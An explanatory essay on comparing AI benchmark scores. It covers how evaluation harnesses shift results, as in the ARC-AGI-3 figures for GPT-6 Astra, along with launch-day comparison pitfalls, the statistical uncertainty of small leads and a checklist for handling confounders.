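Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails by 2.3 with the adapter. The adapter column is more useful to someone building a product on a provider's own interface, and the three models are nearly level there. The Standard column is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a model keeps track of its own discoveries using only its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should succeed in the Standard harness too. The adapter scores are close to the maximum, so they would reveal little about which model is better even if ARC Prize repeated every run.

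### Comparisons at a launch

Developers' comparisons get the most attention on release day, when few outsiders have had time to run their own evaluations. OpenAI featured the 99.9% score on its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had published both figures on launch day, so the dispute was about which one people should quote.

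The choice of harness matters most when someone uses the score to measure progress. ARC Prize's summary table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, but the first score comes from the Standard harness and the second from the adapter. Subtracting them gives a gain of 92 points, of which about 55 remain when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 come from changing the harness. GPT-6 is still far better, so the difference in harness doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which model is stronger.

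Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, observed that Astra seemed to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, but that Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's score on that test could therefore show that Astra did well, but not that it did better than Fable.

Readers can check whether the mismatches matter in the case of OpenAI's November launch. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Astra ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum.

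The nine missing tasks alone probably do not explain the lead, because they make up only about 7% of the test. To gain 5.5 points from them, Fable would have needed to average about 75 percentage points higher on them than on the rest. That is possible only if it scored 25% or less on the rest and near the maximum on these nine.

The claim about cost is weaker, because each model has its own effort scale and the two ran at different points on theirs. Fable at a lower setting might have lost a point or two and cost far less, but readers would need its score and cost at several settings to know. OpenAI avoided this problem when it compared two of its own models, Sol and Astra, on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. It ran both at maximum reasoning, and Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

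### What a four-point lead is worth

Suppose one laboratory reports that model A solved 72% of 500 tasks, and another reports that model B solved 68% of the same number. Even if the protocols were identical, both scores would contain random error. For two independent results, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

The 95% interval for A's lead extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −1.7 to 9.7 points. The data favour A but are compatible with B being slightly better.

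If both laboratories used the same 500 tasks and published the result for each, they could compare the models more precisely by pairing the results. Suppose the models disagree on 100 tasks, of which A solves 60 and B solves 40. The difference is still 20 tasks, or 4 points, but its standard error falls to about 2.0 points because the 400 tasks on which the models agree no longer add noise. The interval then runs from about 0.1 to 7.9. Publishing results by task takes almost no effort and can decide a close comparison, as long as the task identifiers refer to the same tasks at both laboratories.

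Neither calculation allows for differences between the protocols. One way to include them is to treat their effect on the gap as another source of error, with a standard deviation h. If s is the standard error from the tasks, the total is

total standard error = √(s² + h²)

The value of h has to come from experiments or judgement. As a rough guide, suppose the choice of harness could put each model's score anywhere in an 11-point band, the largest effect Epoch AI found for GPT-5. If every position in the band is equally likely, the standard deviation for one model is 11/√12, or about 3.2 points. For the gap between two models in independently chosen harnesses, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 4.5 points.

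| Tasks and protocols | Total standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, same protocol | 2.9 | −1.7 to 9.7 |
| 500 tasks, different harnesses | 5.3 | −6.5 to 14.5 |
| 5,000 tasks, same protocol | 0.9 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| 5,000 tasks, different harnesses | 4.6 | −5.0 to 13.0 |

With 500 tasks, accounting for the harness turns a weak result into a very weak one. The harness matters more with 5,000 tasks, where a test under one protocol would clearly show that A is better. With two different harnesses, the interval again includes zero, because running more tasks reduces only s. If readers wanted to compare models, a laboratory that published the narrow interval would be giving them a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

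The band of 11 points is a crude assumption. It is probably too wide for two good harnesses on a programming test, and it would be far too narrow for ARC-AGI-3. The formula also assumes that the harnesses are as likely to favour B as A. If A's developer spent months on its harness and an outside tester ran B in a minimal one, the comparison is biased towards A, and the middle of the interval should move as well. A simpler check, which avoids choosing h, is to ask how large a harness effect would erase the lead, here 4 points, and whether anyone has measured effects of that size on similar tests. Epoch AI has measured such effects, so the published scores do not establish that A is the better model.

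### From two published scores to a conclusion

A reader who wants to compare two scores can work through four steps:

1. Write down the claim, including whether it concerns the models, the complete systems or their safeguards.
2. List every field in which the two results differ, and every field that one of them omits.
3. Decide for each field whether it belongs to the claim, cannot affect it, or confounds it.
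4. For each confounder, rerun the test, adjust the score, calculate a bound, or decline to compare.

The second step resembles the gate that checks records before a program averages them, but the third needs a person's judgement. The invented comparison of A and B shows how the answers depend on the claim. Here B's laboratory ran only 490 of the 500 tasks, and B solved 333 of those 490, which gives the same 68%.

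| Field | A | B | If the claim is "A is the better model" | If the claim is "A's agent solves more tasks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Developer's own | Public | Confounder; rerun | Part of the system |
| Token limit | 10 million | 2 million | Confounder; rerun | Part of the system, if the report gives the cost |
| Tasks run | 500 | 490 | Confounder; bound | Confounder; bound |
| Scorer | Version 2 | Version 1 | Confounder; regrade | Confounder; regrade |
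| Log format | JSON | Text | No effect | No effect |

Rerunning is the most reliable remedy. It may be enough to run B in A's harness with A's token limit, though running both models in both harnesses is better. If A wins in each, the reader can rule out the harness as the reason for A's lead. If the order changes, as it did for Astra and Fable, the ranking depends on the harness. To correct for a difference in scorers, it is enough to regrade B's saved outputs with A's scorer.

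A reader who cannot rerun a model may be able to adjust its score using anchor models, as is done when a test changes version. Suppose three anchors scored 2, 5 and 8 points higher on A's harness than on B's. Adding the average gain of 5 points would put B at 73%, one point ahead of A. But the gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, so B's own gain could easily be 1 or 9. Including this uncertainty and the sampling error gives an interval for A's lead of roughly −10 to 8 points, which is still too narrow because there are only three anchors. The adjustment therefore removes A's apparent lead but does not show that B is better.

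Bounds are useful when the number of missing tasks is known. B's score on all 500 tasks must lie between 66.6% and 68.6%, whatever the results on the ten missing tasks. A therefore scored at least 3.4 points higher in these two runs, and the missing tasks cannot have created the lead. Bounds do not help with a difference in harness or prompt, because the score could then have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

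Declining to compare is the right choice if a confounder remains and nobody can measure or bound its effect. This happens often, since most published results omit basic settings. A writer can still report both numbers, for example: "A's developer reports 72% in its own harness. An outside tester reports 68% for B in a public one. Nobody has run both models in the same harness." Without the last sentence, readers may rank the models from these scores.
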